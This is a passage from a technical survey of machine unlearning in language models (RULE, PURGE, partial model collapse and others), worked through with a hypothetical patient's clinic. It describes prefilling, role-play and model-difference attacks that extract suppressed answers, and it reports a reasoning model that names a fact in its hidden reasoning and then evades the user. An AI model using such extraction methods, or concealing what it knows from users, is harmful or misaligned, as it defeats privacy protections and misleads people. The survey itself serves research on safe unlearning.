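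The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of a deleted text exactly. For the benchmark data, the prompt was the first half of the text or, for TOFU, the question. For the invented patient notes, the prompt contained facts such as a name and date of birth.

| Deleted text | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news (Phi-1.5) | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
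| TOFU (Phi-1.5) | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biology papers (Phi-1.5) | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Patient notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The gains were smaller with Llama-2-7B, which had already memorised more of the news. The score rose from 38.4% with the original model alone to 43.8% with both models.

A developer could therefore do everything Mara Ilic asked and still make her data easier to find. Releasing the new model improves the chance that someone who downloaded the old one can extract the hospital letter. Wu and colleagues tried to disguise the change by retraining with up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, but this helped only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better but severely damaged the model.

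This kind of leakage comes from the difference between two models and would remain even if the developer stopped training on forget answers. The trace in the multiple-choice experiment is more dangerous in one respect, because an observer needs only the unlearned model to find it.

### Isolating the use of answers

NPO and partial model collapse differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the forget answers. NPO lowers the probability of a fixed text, whereas partial model collapse raises the probability of replies it has just sampled. The trace that Scholten and colleagues found could come from the answers, from lowering the probability of any text without limit, or from both.

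DPO with refusals and training on refusals alone are a closer match, because they differ mainly in whether the loss includes the forget answer. In Chen and colleagues' Enron experiment, adding the answers reduced disclosure on direct questions from 16.7% to zero. It made little difference when the prompt contained examples (30.6% against 32.6%) or after fine-tuning (66.0% against 67.7%), even though the DPO model received more fine-tuning. Training on the answers therefore helped hide the details but neither removed nor strengthened them. The DPO model also scored much lower on ordinary news questions, at 10.0 against 29.0 with refusals alone.

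On TOFU, the order reversed after fine-tuning, with 32.1% for DPO and 27.4% for refusals alone. The forget set has about 84 questions, so the difference is four questions.

Comparing training with and without the sensitive details, while keeping the method the same, is another way to isolate the effect of the answers. This comparison also gives no sign that training against an answer strengthens it. These studies include no equivalent test for suppression traces. Running the multiple-choice test on models trained with DPO and models trained on refusals alone would show whether adding "the Harrow kidney clinic" as the worse reply is enough to make it the least likely option.

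## Training on queries with refusals and rewards

Training on refusals alone, which hid so little in Chen and colleagues' Enron experiment, is the simplest method that needs no forget answers. The developer trains the model to answer each forget query with a refusal template, a fixed reply such as "I don't know". With r again standing for the refusal's probability, the loss is

L = −log r

or, with a retain term,

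L = −log r − log p_R

Neither version includes the probability of "the Harrow kidney clinic", but that probability still falls because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1. Suppose the model becomes so likely to open with "I don't know" that the probability of opening with "the" drops from 0.9 to 0.02. The probability of the whole answer then drops from 0.46 to 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.01. The last three factors need not change, so the model may still finish the answer if someone writes the first word.

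### Why refusals spread

The loss does not determine which feature of a query triggers a refusal. Suppose the forget set holds twenty questions about Mara Ilic's health. A model fits this set perfectly if it refuses every question that names her, every question about clinics, or every question of any kind. A retain set of ordinary questions rules out a model that refuses everything, but it rules out one that refuses all questions about clinics only if it includes such questions.

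*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, not the group that invented NPO) tested refusal training on Llama 3 8B, using RWKU's probes about famous people. On probes about the person to be forgotten, the average word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 76.9 to 57.1. The refusals missed many of these probes, especially fill-in-the-blank sentences, where overlap fell only from 85.6 to 77.1, compared with a fall from 70.3 to 43.0 on direct questions. The refusals also spread to some probes about closely related people and subjects, which the model should still answer, and overlap there fell from 87.6 to 77.4.

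Refusal training looks much better on TOFU than on RWKU. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced overlap on two authors from 0.99 to 0.18 while preserving the model's utility. DPO, which also trains against the forget answers, only reduced it to 0.26. But TOFU's overlap score uses the same questions as the training, whereas RWKU's probes are worded differently. A model can learn to refuse twenty particular questions about Mara Ilic and still answer a different one.

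### RULE

RULE, short for reinforcement unlearning (and unrelated to Reisizadeh and colleagues' RULE), tries to correct both faults. The procedure has three steps.

1. **Refusal fine-tuning.** The model trains on forget queries paired with refusals. The templates come from TOFU, but GPT-4o-mini adds the person's name to each, as in "I'm not certain about Stephen King", so that the model connects the refusal with him.
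2. **Boundary queries.** GPT-4o-mini rewrites forget queries to ask the same kind of question about someone else, for example J.K. Rowling instead of Stephen King. The model should answer these.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model samples several replies to each forget query and boundary query. A program scores every reply, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

The score, or reward, depends on the kind of query:

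- forget query: reward = ½ [the reply contains a refusal] + ½ [the reply names the person]
- boundary query: reward = ½ [the reply contains no refusal] + ½ [the reply overlaps enough with the original model's reply]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The program detects refusals by searching for patterns such as "don't know" and "not sure". Zhang and colleagues found that this method agreed with human judgement in over 95% of the replies they checked.

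Computing this reward does not require the forget answer, so the reward cannot detect when a response discloses it. "I don't know which clinic treats Mara Ilic" earns 1, and a bare "I don't know" earns ½. "Mara Ilic attends the Harrow kidney clinic" also earns ½, because it names her. "I don't know much about Mara Ilic, but she attends the Harrow kidney clinic" earns the full 1. The low overlap scores below suggest that models rarely learn to hedge and then disclose, but the reward does not discourage it.

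Swapping names also works better for celebrities than for private people. A question about J.K. Rowling's first novel is harmless, but "Which clinic treats Daniel Reed?" may be as private as the question about Mara Ilic. If RULE rewarded the model for answering, it would train the model to disclose or invent other patients' clinics. A developer would need harmless questions that resemble the one about Ilic in other ways, such as "Which clinics in Harrow treat kidney disease?"

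### The group-relative update

RULE can use several reinforcement-learning algorithms. The main one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each reply against the other replies to the same query. The result is the reply's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model gives four replies to "Which clinic treats Mara Ilic?". The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

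| Sampled reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know which clinic treats Mara Ilic." | 1 | +1 |
| "The Harrow kidney clinic." | 0 | −1 |
| "The Croydon kidney clinic." | 0 | −1 |
| "I'm not sure where Mara Ilic is treated." | 1 | +1 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the two refusals and lowers it for every token in the other two replies. GRPO limits how far one update can move a probability and penalizes drift from a reference model, which for RULE is the model after refusal fine-tuning.

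The second reply in the table is the forget answer. The developer never supplied it, but the model produced it, and the update lowers its probability much as gradient ascent would. A model that names the clinic in 46% of its replies has a 91% chance of naming it at least once in four replies. The update also lowers the probability of the wrong guess about Croydon, because the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true.

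If all four replies earn 0, the mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. RULE therefore begins with refusal fine-tuning. If a model refused only 1% of the time, about 4% of its early groups of four would contain a refusal, and it would learn nothing from the rest. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the refusal stage, the overlap score on forget probes fell only from 76.9 to 71.4, compared with 27.7 when they included it. They also tried replacing the stage with an instruction to refuse, used only during sampling. This lowered the score to 44.2, but the score on related subjects fell further than with full RULE.

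The boundary queries matter just as much. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated queries about other people in the benchmark. The forget score fell to 19.9, better than full RULE's, but the score on related subjects dropped from 87.6 to 23.6 because the model had learned to refuse almost anything similar. Ordinary retain data would probably not have prevented this, because the model has to be trained on examples that differ from the forget queries in little except the name.

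### How well RULE works

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on RWKU. The first two columns measure overlap with the answers the model should no longer give, so lower is better. For naturalness, another language model scores the replies to forget probes on readability, helpfulness and truthfulness.

| Model | All forget probes | Attacks only | Related subjects | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
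| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 57.1 | 51.2 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 45.4 | 43.2 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 42.2 | 76.5 | 30.5 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 38.3 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 35.0 | 64.2 | 81.6 |

RULE with GRPO suppressed the answers more than NPO did and kept almost as much knowledge of related subjects. This is strong evidence that a developer can get a model to withhold answers without providing them. But the advantage comes from ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. Against attacks such as role play, plain NPO did slightly better.

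The paper's two headline figures come from different versions of its method. The Reinforce++ version, which compares each reply with the whole batch instead of its group, scored 17.5 points higher on forgetting than the best baseline, but it made the model lose more knowledge of related subjects than any other method in the table did. The GRPO version produced the 16.3-point gain in naturalness.

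The naturalness score also favours the kind of reply that RULE trains. The judge's instructions list "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" as an example of a reply that earns top marks for helpfulness, and "I don't know" as an example of one that earns the lowest. In one of the paper's examples, the model replies "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" and gets full marks for truthfulness, although the original model knew a lot about him. RULE's refusals read far better than NPO's output, which keeps repeating "11 years old?" in the same example. But a refusal that names the person also reveals whom the developer made the model forget.

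Zhang and colleagues argue theoretically that RULE makes fewer mistakes than refusal fine-tuning. They compare upper bounds on the two error rates, but the bound for refusal fine-tuning assumes the worst case, in which the model refuses every question it should answer. In the experiment, the model trained with refusal fine-tuning kept most of its score on related subjects, so the ablations support RULE better than the theorem does.

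According to the paper's summary, RULE needs "only 12% forget set and 8% synthesized boundary data". These percentages compare numbers of training tokens. The forget queries contain 12.1% as much text as the forget data given to gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, and the boundary queries contain 8.03% as much text as those methods' retain data. The percentages are low because a question is much shorter than a passage that answers it, not because RULE learned to withhold a person's whole biography from 12% of the facts. They also seem to leave out the replies that the model generates during reinforcement learning, since they describe the data that the developer supplies. Training still took only about half an hour per person on four graphics processors.

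On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, RULE used 2.9% of the tokens in each set. With Llama-2-7B, verbatim recall fell from 58.4 to 0.0 and factual recall from 63.9 to 0.9, while the score on knowledge the model should keep stayed at about 55. With a retain term, NPO and SimNPO kept more of that knowledge, but factual recall stayed at 23 or higher.

This experiment used more sensitive text than the term "query-only" suggests. Zhang and colleagues generated the questions by having GPT-4o-mini write three question-answer pairs for each passage they gave it from the novels. The refusal stage then trained the model to refuse 841 of these questions and 841 raw passages given as prompts. The loss covered only the refusals, but the training program still processed the copyrighted text. For Mara Ilic, the equivalent would be pasting in the hospital letter as a query.

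### Replaying the hard cases

With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every reply earns the maximum reward. Late in training, the model handles most queries well, so much of its sampling produces such groups. Pang and colleagues designed ReRULE to reduce this waste. Early in training, ReRULE saves every group whose mean reward falls below a threshold. Later, each training step includes some of these saved groups as well as new ones. Because the model has changed since it generated the saved replies, ReRULE weights each one by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the earlier model was.

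On MUSE, this replay raised the score on knowledge to keep from 46.3 to 56.2 and left the forget scores unchanged. But the 46.3 comes from Pang and colleagues' own run of RULE, and the original paper reports 55.6 for the same model and benchmark. The replay may therefore have made up for a weaker run instead of improving on RULE at its best. A control experiment supports the choice of groups to save, since the score stayed at 46.3 when the program saved random groups.

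On RWKU, replay lowered the overall forget score from 27.7 to 24.2 and the attack score from 38.3 to 33.2, while scores on related subjects hardly changed. Naturalness fell from 89.1 to 82.1. Replay brought no gain on TOFU, which Pang and colleagues attribute to that benchmark's smaller share of hard cases. It increased training time by at most 11%.

Pang and colleagues state that with the 0.4 threshold used for MUSE, the program saves only replies with a reward of 0. Replaying a group in which every reply earned 0 would be pointless, because every advantage would also be 0. The benefit must therefore come from groups with a low average reward and at least one better reply.

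Replay creates a new privacy problem because the saved replies can contain the sensitive answers. A forget query has a low reward when the model fails to refuse, often by giving the answer. One of the paper's hard cases asks how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts, and the model is supposed to withhold the answer, "fourteen". The program keeps up to 1,200 groups of eight replies on MUSE. In Mara Ilic's case, the saved groups could contain many copies of "the Harrow kidney clinic" next to her name. A developer who never asked for the answer would still have to secure and delete these replies.

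### PURGE

RULE rewards the model for refusing, whatever else the reply contains. PURGE rewards it for leaving out particular facts, so someone has to list them. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, built the list for each person as follows. The target model answers a set of questions about the person. GPT-4 reads the answers and picks out names, titles, places and other items that identify them. People then check the items and keep the 50 most descriptive. The reward is

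reward = 1 if the reply contains no item on the list, and 0 otherwise

The forget set for training contains only questions, but the reward program checks every reply against a list of the sensitive facts. For Mara Ilic, GPT-4 and the human checkers would read her clinic's name, and the list would have to stay on the server until training ended. Like the files that CONFS and MAGE create, the list would gather many details about her in one place.

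Other language models can replace GPT-4. Zaradoukas and colleagues tried five, including the open model Llama 3.1 405B, with Stephen King as the target. The results varied, but no particular model was essential, so a developer could do the extraction in-house.

This reward gives a different update for the four sampled replies about Mara Ilic. If the list contains "Harrow kidney clinic", the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are about +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. The update makes only the reply with the true answer less probable, and it reinforces the false claim about Croydon as much as the two refusals.

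PURGE needs no refusal stage because any reply without a listed item counts as a success. If the model had a 46% chance of naming the clinic, 87% of groups of four replies would contain both successes and failures. The training signal is much weaker for a fact the model has memorised almost perfectly. If it gave the answer 99% of the time, all four replies would score 0 in 96% of groups. The signal also fades near the end of training. Once the answer appears in only 1% of replies, all four replies get full marks in 96% of groups. The model learns nothing from those groups, even though repeated sampling could still reveal the answer.

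The main experiment used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on famous people from RWKU. The scores again measure word overlap with the correct answers, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Attacks | Questions on related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Instruction to forget in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
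| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| PURGE | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

PURGE did better than refusal fine-tuning, but the forgetting was modest. On direct questions, the model kept about 80% of its original overlap with the correct answers after PURGE, while NPO halved it. Against attacks, PURGE did no better than an instruction in the prompt. The scores also varied a lot, with a spread of 0.26 on direct questions, more than twice the average drop. Some of that variation existed before unlearning, so the drop for each person would be a fairer test of the method's reliability.

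The model's other abilities declined only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 64.4%, and the reasoning score fell by one point. Zaradoukas and colleagues summarise their results as 11% unlearning effectiveness with 98% of the original utility. Utility is easier to preserve when the model changes so little. Mara Ilic would not accept a model that still gave most of its original answers.

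The TOFU results are weaker still. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹⁹, far below the 0.05 threshold. No method in that comparison met it, but NPO and SimNPO reached about 10⁻¹⁰, and AltPO about 10⁻⁶.

Zaradoukas and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the model mentions a listed item. In the idealised form of the bound, the rate shrinks towards zero with each update. In practice, limited samples and the drift penalty hold the model near its starting point, so they also consider a second, more realistic form. It guarantees only that the final rate will not exceed the original model's, so a developer could not promise Mara Ilic much based on it.

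PURGE's forget set has about 22 times fewer tokens than NPO's and 46 times fewer than DPO's, but only 1.2 times fewer than refusal fine-tuning's. Like RULE's 12%, these ratios measure the amount of text supplied, and they indicate little about computing time.

In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked for Stephen King's first novel and answers "The Sun Also Rises", which Ernest Hemingway wrote. In another, it is asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, "Paper Roses", and answers "Paper Rosie". That reply avoids an exact match with the title but makes it easy to guess. Similarly, a model could answer "She sees a kidney specialist in Harrow", which does not contain the words "Harrow kidney clinic" but still discloses where she is treated. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not directly capture paraphrases.

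A second language model can score replies by meaning instead. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses this approach to suppress a model's knowledge of a famous algorithm before testing whether the model can rediscover it. After a preparatory training stage, GRPO rewards replies based on whether they reveal the algorithm and whether they are readable. Scoring by meaning could catch both the paraphrase and the near miss. A judge model can recognise a well-known algorithm without help, but it would need the answer in its instructions to recognise Mara Ilic's clinic.

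### Filters that leave the weights alone

A developer can also leave the model as it is and intercept the question. DRAGON, a system from 2025, uses a small detector to flag prompts about material the model should not discuss. A separate guard model then writes reasoning instructions that steer the main model's reply. The weights do not change, so the rest of the model's knowledge stays intact and the developer can add a new unlearning request without retraining the main model. A false alarm can still cause a needless refusal, as refusal training can.

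The information a filter needs depends on whether it checks prompts or outputs. A detector that checks prompts can work from forget queries or a name. Pang and colleagues describe another system, Guard, whose classifier checks the model's output for information related to the forget data. To catch "the Harrow kidney clinic" in the output, a filter needs some representation of the answer, so it has the same difficulty as PURGE's list.

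The PURGE comparison includes an even simpler version, with no detector, in which the model is instructed to behave as if it had never known about the person. This barely changed its answers to direct questions. Zaradoukas and colleagues also show a reasoning model under such an instruction. When asked who wrote *The Shining*, it names Stephen King in its hidden reasoning, where anyone with access can read the answer, and then gives the user an evasive reply.

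A filter also has to run for as long as the model does, so the developer must keep Mara Ilic's name, or something derived from it, in the detector for all that time. RULE and PURGE need their data only until training ends. Releasing the weights also defeats the filter, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

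## Training on the model's own responses to the queries

RULE rewards a reply for refusing, and PURGE rewards it for leaving out the items on a list. Partial model collapse (PMC), which Scholten and colleagues proposed, samples several of the model's own replies to a forget query and trains the model on the one that least resembles its original answer. It uses neither a refusal template nor a list. The idea comes from model collapse, a fault in generative models that researchers normally try to prevent.

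### Model collapse

When a generative model trains repeatedly on its own output, the output can lose almost all its variety, which is called model collapse. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *A gentle introduction to collapse-based machine unlearning*, explain it with a lottery machine that holds balls of ten colours. Someone draws 100 balls, then restocks the machine with colours in the same proportions as the draw. By chance, one colour comes up slightly more often than before, which makes it more likely to be drawn in the next round. A colour that isn't drawn in some round never returns, so after enough rounds only one colour remains.

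Suppose there are two colours, each round has *n* draws, and *i* of the last *n* balls were red. Each ball in the next round is then red with probability i/n. Once *i* reaches 0 or *n*, it stays there, and the machine always reaches one of these two states eventually. Scholten and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to *n*.

*Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes early collapse, in which rare outputs disappear, from late collapse, in which the output no longer reflects the diversity of the original data. It also notes a complaint that researchers use "collapse" for several different failures. In PMC, collapse means that the model's replies to a query narrow to one kind, not that the model loses its general abilities.

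Adding real data in every round can prevent collapse. PMC builds on what happens when someone adds back only part of the data. Suppose each round mixes the newly drawn balls with a fixed supply in seven of the ten colours. Those seven cannot disappear, but the other three can, and eventually do. The same happens without any chance effects, because the fixed supply dilutes the unwanted colours. If the retained data has weight α and the model's own output has weight 1, the distribution after *t* rounds is

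pₜ = (1 − kᵗ) × p_retain + kᵗ × p₀, where k = 1/(1 + α)

With α = 1, the share of the original distribution halves in each round and is below 0.1% after ten.

A developer who wants a model to unlearn Mara Ilic's clinic has no such supply. The developer would need acceptable replies to the question about her clinic, but the retain set contains answers to other questions. PMC therefore has to find better replies among those the model already gives.

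### How PMC chooses a reply

PMC repeats four steps.

1. The current model gives *n* sampled replies to each forget query.
2. A program compares every reply *x* with *y*, the reply that the original model gave when it chose the most probable token at each step. The reward is r(x) = 1 − ROUGE-L(x, y), so it is highest when the two have no words in common.
3. A preference model picks one reply, favouring those with a high reward.
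4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the chosen reply and on examples from the retain set. The next round samples from the updated model.

The preference model is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for comparisons between items. It chooses reply xᵢ with probability

Pr[xᵢ] = e^(r(xᵢ)/τ) / ( e^(r(x₁)/τ) + … + e^(r(xₙ)/τ) )

A small constant τ makes the choice depend more strongly on the reward. In Mara Ilic's case, *y* is "the Harrow kidney clinic". The table shows four possible replies, with overlap measured as recall.

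| Sampled reply | Overlap with *y* | Reward | Chance of selection if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Harrow kidney clinic." | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| "She attends the kidney clinic in Harrow." | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "The Croydon kidney clinic." | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "There is no public information." | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

If τ = 0.1, the last reply's chance rises to 0.999. In their experiments, Scholten and colleagues simply took the reply with the highest reward, or the earliest one if several tied. Replies the model is more likely to give tend to appear earlier, so this rule slightly favours them.

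If x̂ is the chosen reply, the loss for one forget query and one retain example is

L = −log P(x̂ | q) − λ log p_R

where λ sets the weight of the retain term. This is the loss for refusal training with the fixed refusal replaced by x̂. The replies that PMC rejects do not enter the loss at all, whereas the update in RULE and PURGE pushes low-scoring replies down directly. In PMC, "the Harrow kidney clinic" becomes less probable only because other replies become more probable.

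### The convergence theorem

Scholten and colleagues describe an ideal version of this procedure, in which each round produces the distribution

pₜ₊₁ = argmaxₚ { λ E[log p(x | q)] + E[log p(x̂ | q)] }

The first average is over questions and answers from the retain set. The second is over forget queries and over replies x̂ chosen from *n* samples of the current distribution pₜ. Their theorem states that, for every forget query, as the number of rounds grows,

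E[e^(r(x))] → e^(r*) and Var[e^(r(x))] → 0

where r* is the highest possible reward. In other words, the model ends up giving only replies with the highest reward. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward is bounded, and the original model gives replies with the highest reward some probability above zero.
- No query belongs to both the forget set and the retain set.
- Each round finds the exact optimum, with no error from sampling and no limit on which distributions the model can represent.

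Under these assumptions, the two averages separate into independent problems. With τ = 1, each round multiplies the probability of a reply *x* to a forget query by

H(x) = E[ n e^(r(x)) / ( e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(xₙ₋₁)) ) ]

where the other *n* − 1 replies are fresh samples. A reply with a higher reward has a larger H. If every reply had the same reward, H would equal 1 and nothing would change.

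The theorem's result therefore comes from selection. Ordinary model collapse comes from a buildup of sampling errors, which the theorem assumes do not occur. The theorem also assumes that the two averages are independent, which is false for a real model because it uses the same weights for every query. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues list more realistic assumptions as future work in *Turning Model Collapse from a Bug into a Feature for Machine Unlearning*.

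The theorem also guarantees only a high reward. "She is on dialysis" shares no words with "the Harrow kidney clinic", so it earns the maximum reward even though it reveals Mara Ilic's illness.

### How fast the answer fades

Suppose that PMC always picks a reply that doesn't name the clinic if there is one. The chosen reply names the clinic only if all *n* samples do. If the model names it with probability p₀ at the start, ideal updates change that probability to p₀ⁿ after one round and to p₀ to the power nᵗ after *t* rounds. The table uses *n* = 5.

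| Round | Start at 0.46 | Start at 0.9 | Start at 0.999 | Start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 0.07 | 0.975 | 1 |
| 3 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

If the model always names the clinic, every sample is the same, PMC has nothing better to choose, and the probability stays at 1.

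Real training is less favourable than the table because each update uses one group of samples, not the average over all possible groups. If all five replies name the clinic, the program must still pick one, and fine-tuning on it makes the clinic more probable. If the model starts with a 0.9 probability of naming the clinic, there is a 59% chance that all five replies name it in the first round. If it starts at 0.999, there is a 90% chance that all 100 samples from 20 epochs name the clinic, even if training doesn't strengthen the answer. Training on other forget queries might still help, since new habits such as refusing can spread from one query to another.

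A developer can make unusual replies more common by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of the possible tokens more even. For example, if one of two possible tokens has a probability of 99.9%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the other's probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Scholten and colleagues found that higher temperatures improved forgetting, but the model lost utility above 1.5. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which also uses self-generated text, reports a similar tradeoff. Its method worked best at a temperature of 2.0 when sampling from the 100 most probable tokens, and did worse at 0.7 and 5.0.

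Another setting had the opposite effect in the PMC experiments, usually limiting the model to the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If one token has more than 95%, the model can only choose that token. A fact can therefore be certain to appear in the training responses even when the model gives alternatives a small probability.

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle be fully certain of an answer, but say they have not seen this in practice because language models keep a broad enough range of replies. Their experiments do show a milder form of the problem. In one series of runs, Phi-1.5 reached the highest reward only with ten or more samples per query, and with ten it took until the eighth epoch. With fewer samples, it settled on replies that still overlapped with the original answer.

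*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1. Early replies about famous algorithms usually earned 0, so the researchers had to train the model to refuse first. This problem is less severe for PMC because its reward has intermediate values, so some reply nearly always scores slightly better than the others. With a long answer, however, a reply may score better only because its wording changed, while the content stayed the same.

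### Results on TOFU

Scholten and colleagues tested PMC on the largest standard TOFU task, forgetting 20 authors and the 400 question-answer pairs about them. They used Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared PMC with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, DPO and training on refusals alone. They ran each method with 100 combinations of settings, five times each. Training Gemma took a lot of compute, so they ran each combination on it only once and left out DPO and NPO.

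They scored forgetting by the overlap between the model's replies and the true answers, on both the forget queries and a reworded version of them. They measured utility as the average overlap on questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. On all three models, PMC achieved combinations of forgetting and utility that the other methods did not match. The others could also forget, but they lost more utility. NPO, SimNPO and DPO stopped improving after about ten epochs on Phi-1.5, while PMC was still forgetting more at 20.

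These scores suit PMC particularly well because the test measures almost exactly what PMC optimises. PMC trains the model to overlap less with the original model's replies, and the next table shows how closely those replies matched the true answers.

| Model | Overlap on forget queries before training on TOFU | Overlap after training on TOFU | Utility after training on TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
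| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Models that had never read about the invented authors still had overlap scores between 0.27 and 0.45, so pushing the score to zero makes the model behave less like one that never saw the data. Yoon and colleagues classify PMC as knowledge editing for a related reason. They think it overwrites the model's behaviour without removing the influence of the training data.

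Scholten and colleagues aim to remove information from the model's output, which they regard as one part of unlearning. They consider a single retrained model a poor standard because another training run could produce a model with quite different properties. They say it is an open question whether PMC brings a model closer to a retrained one.

PMC did little damage outside TOFU. On MMLU and two sets of school science questions, scores fell by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with the models as first released, except that Phi-1.5 lost 7.3 points on the easier science questions, from 76.2% to 68.9%. Training on TOFU may have caused some of these losses before PMC began.

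Utility dropped sharply in the epoch when the model's replies to forget queries collapsed, then recovered quickly. A developer who stopped training then would get a much worse model than one who continued for another epoch or two.

Sampling adds to the training time. With 400 queries, ten samples each and 20 epochs, the model has to write 80,000 replies. On one Nvidia H200 graphics processor, 20 epochs took up to 40 minutes for Phi-1.5 and about 20 minutes for Llama, and ten epochs took about 200 minutes for Gemma. PMC was slower than the other methods on Phi-1.5 and comparable on the two larger models. A faster version of PMC stops sampling for a query once it has found a reply with the highest reward. It saved a lot of time on Phi-1.5 but little on the other two models, and it may reduce utility.

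### Repeated sampling and fixed openings

After refusal training, a model can still assign the answer most of its original probability once a reply gets past the first few words. To test whether PMC has the same weakness, Scholten and colleagues drew 100 replies to each forget query from unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and recorded the highest overlap between any reply and the true answer. They then repeated the test with a prefilling attack, which forces the reply to begin with "The answer is:".

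Models trained on refusals leaked little of the true answers under ordinary sampling, but a lot when the opening of the reply was fixed. Models trained with DPO revealed the entire answer to a few questions even under ordinary sampling. After PMC, almost no reply to any question overlapped with the true answer in either test.

Scholten and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training replies. In an early round, PMC may choose "the Croydon kidney clinic", which begins like the original answer but then differs, so training also changes the probabilities of later words.

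A simpler explanation may be that the model in this test gave empty replies, which would be why a hundred of them revealed nothing. Scholten and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B typically ended up giving empty replies to forget queries, and the reward gives an empty reply the maximum score. This still protects the answer from someone who can only ask questions, but it shows little about whether the model has lost the knowledge.

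A relearning test would show more about that, but Scholten and colleagues leave one to future work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a suitable design with NPO and RMU. After unlearning, the model is trained again on 80% of the facts and tested on the other 20%, which share as little information as possible with the rest.

### What the model replies instead

Besides empty replies, Scholten and colleagues commonly found generic refusals, invented facts and gibberish. The refusals included "There is no public information" and "Aw, shucks, I'm just a language model." The reward does not require a refusal, but Scholten and colleagues hypothesize that such phrases are so common in ordinary training data that the model produces them when its first answer no longer earns a reward.

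An invented fact can harm the person unlearning is meant to protect. If the model replied "Barnet General Hospital", it would earn the full reward, because the name shares no words with "the Harrow kidney clinic". Mara Ilic's clinic would stay private, but users would read a false statement about her health care. A developer could add a penalty for invented facts and gibberish, which Scholten and colleagues propose as future work. A program that penalises false statements about her would need the true facts for comparison, but one that favours refusals would not.

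### Whether PMC avoids the forget answer

Nobody has to give PMC the name of the clinic, but the name can still enter the training program in two ways.

One way the sensitive answer can enter the training data is through the model's sampled replies. If the model names the clinic in 46% of its replies, at least one of five replies will contain the name 95% of the time. PMC has to train on the name only when all five contain it, which happens 2% of the time. If the model initially names the clinic in 90% of its replies, all five will contain it 59% of the time.

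Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the model's early samples may contain sensitive information. They argue that the model quickly stops producing it, so training no longer exposes the model to the answer, whereas gradient ascent keeps using the same answer until the end.

Their evidence is a run with Llama-3.2-3B and 20 samples per query. The average reward reached its maximum within 50 training steps, or two epochs, meaning that the samples no longer shared any words with the original replies. The true answers also became less probable, although PMC never trained against them. In those two epochs, the model wrote 16,000 replies, and the program selected 800 of them for training. Scholten and colleagues do not report how many of these contained a forget answer. Even if all 800 did, PMC would use answers less often than NPO, which processes 4,000 answers in ten epochs on the same forget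 set. However, PMC makes the text it trains on more probable, whereas NPO makes it less probable.

Exposure can last longer with other models. Phi-1.5 took eight epochs in the runs with ten samples, and Gemma had not reached the highest reward after ten epochs in the computing-time test. Both models reached it with some other settings.

The other way is through the reward, which compares every sample with the original model's reply. On TOFU, those replies were close in wording to the true answers. For Mara Ilic, the program would store "the Harrow kidney clinic" next to the question about her until training ended, so the developer would have a paired forget set written by the model. PURGE has a similar file because its list of forbidden items also comes from the model's own output, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) explains. The stored reply doesn't enter PMC's loss unless the model happens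 to sample it again, so the risk is secondary leakage, not strengthened memory.

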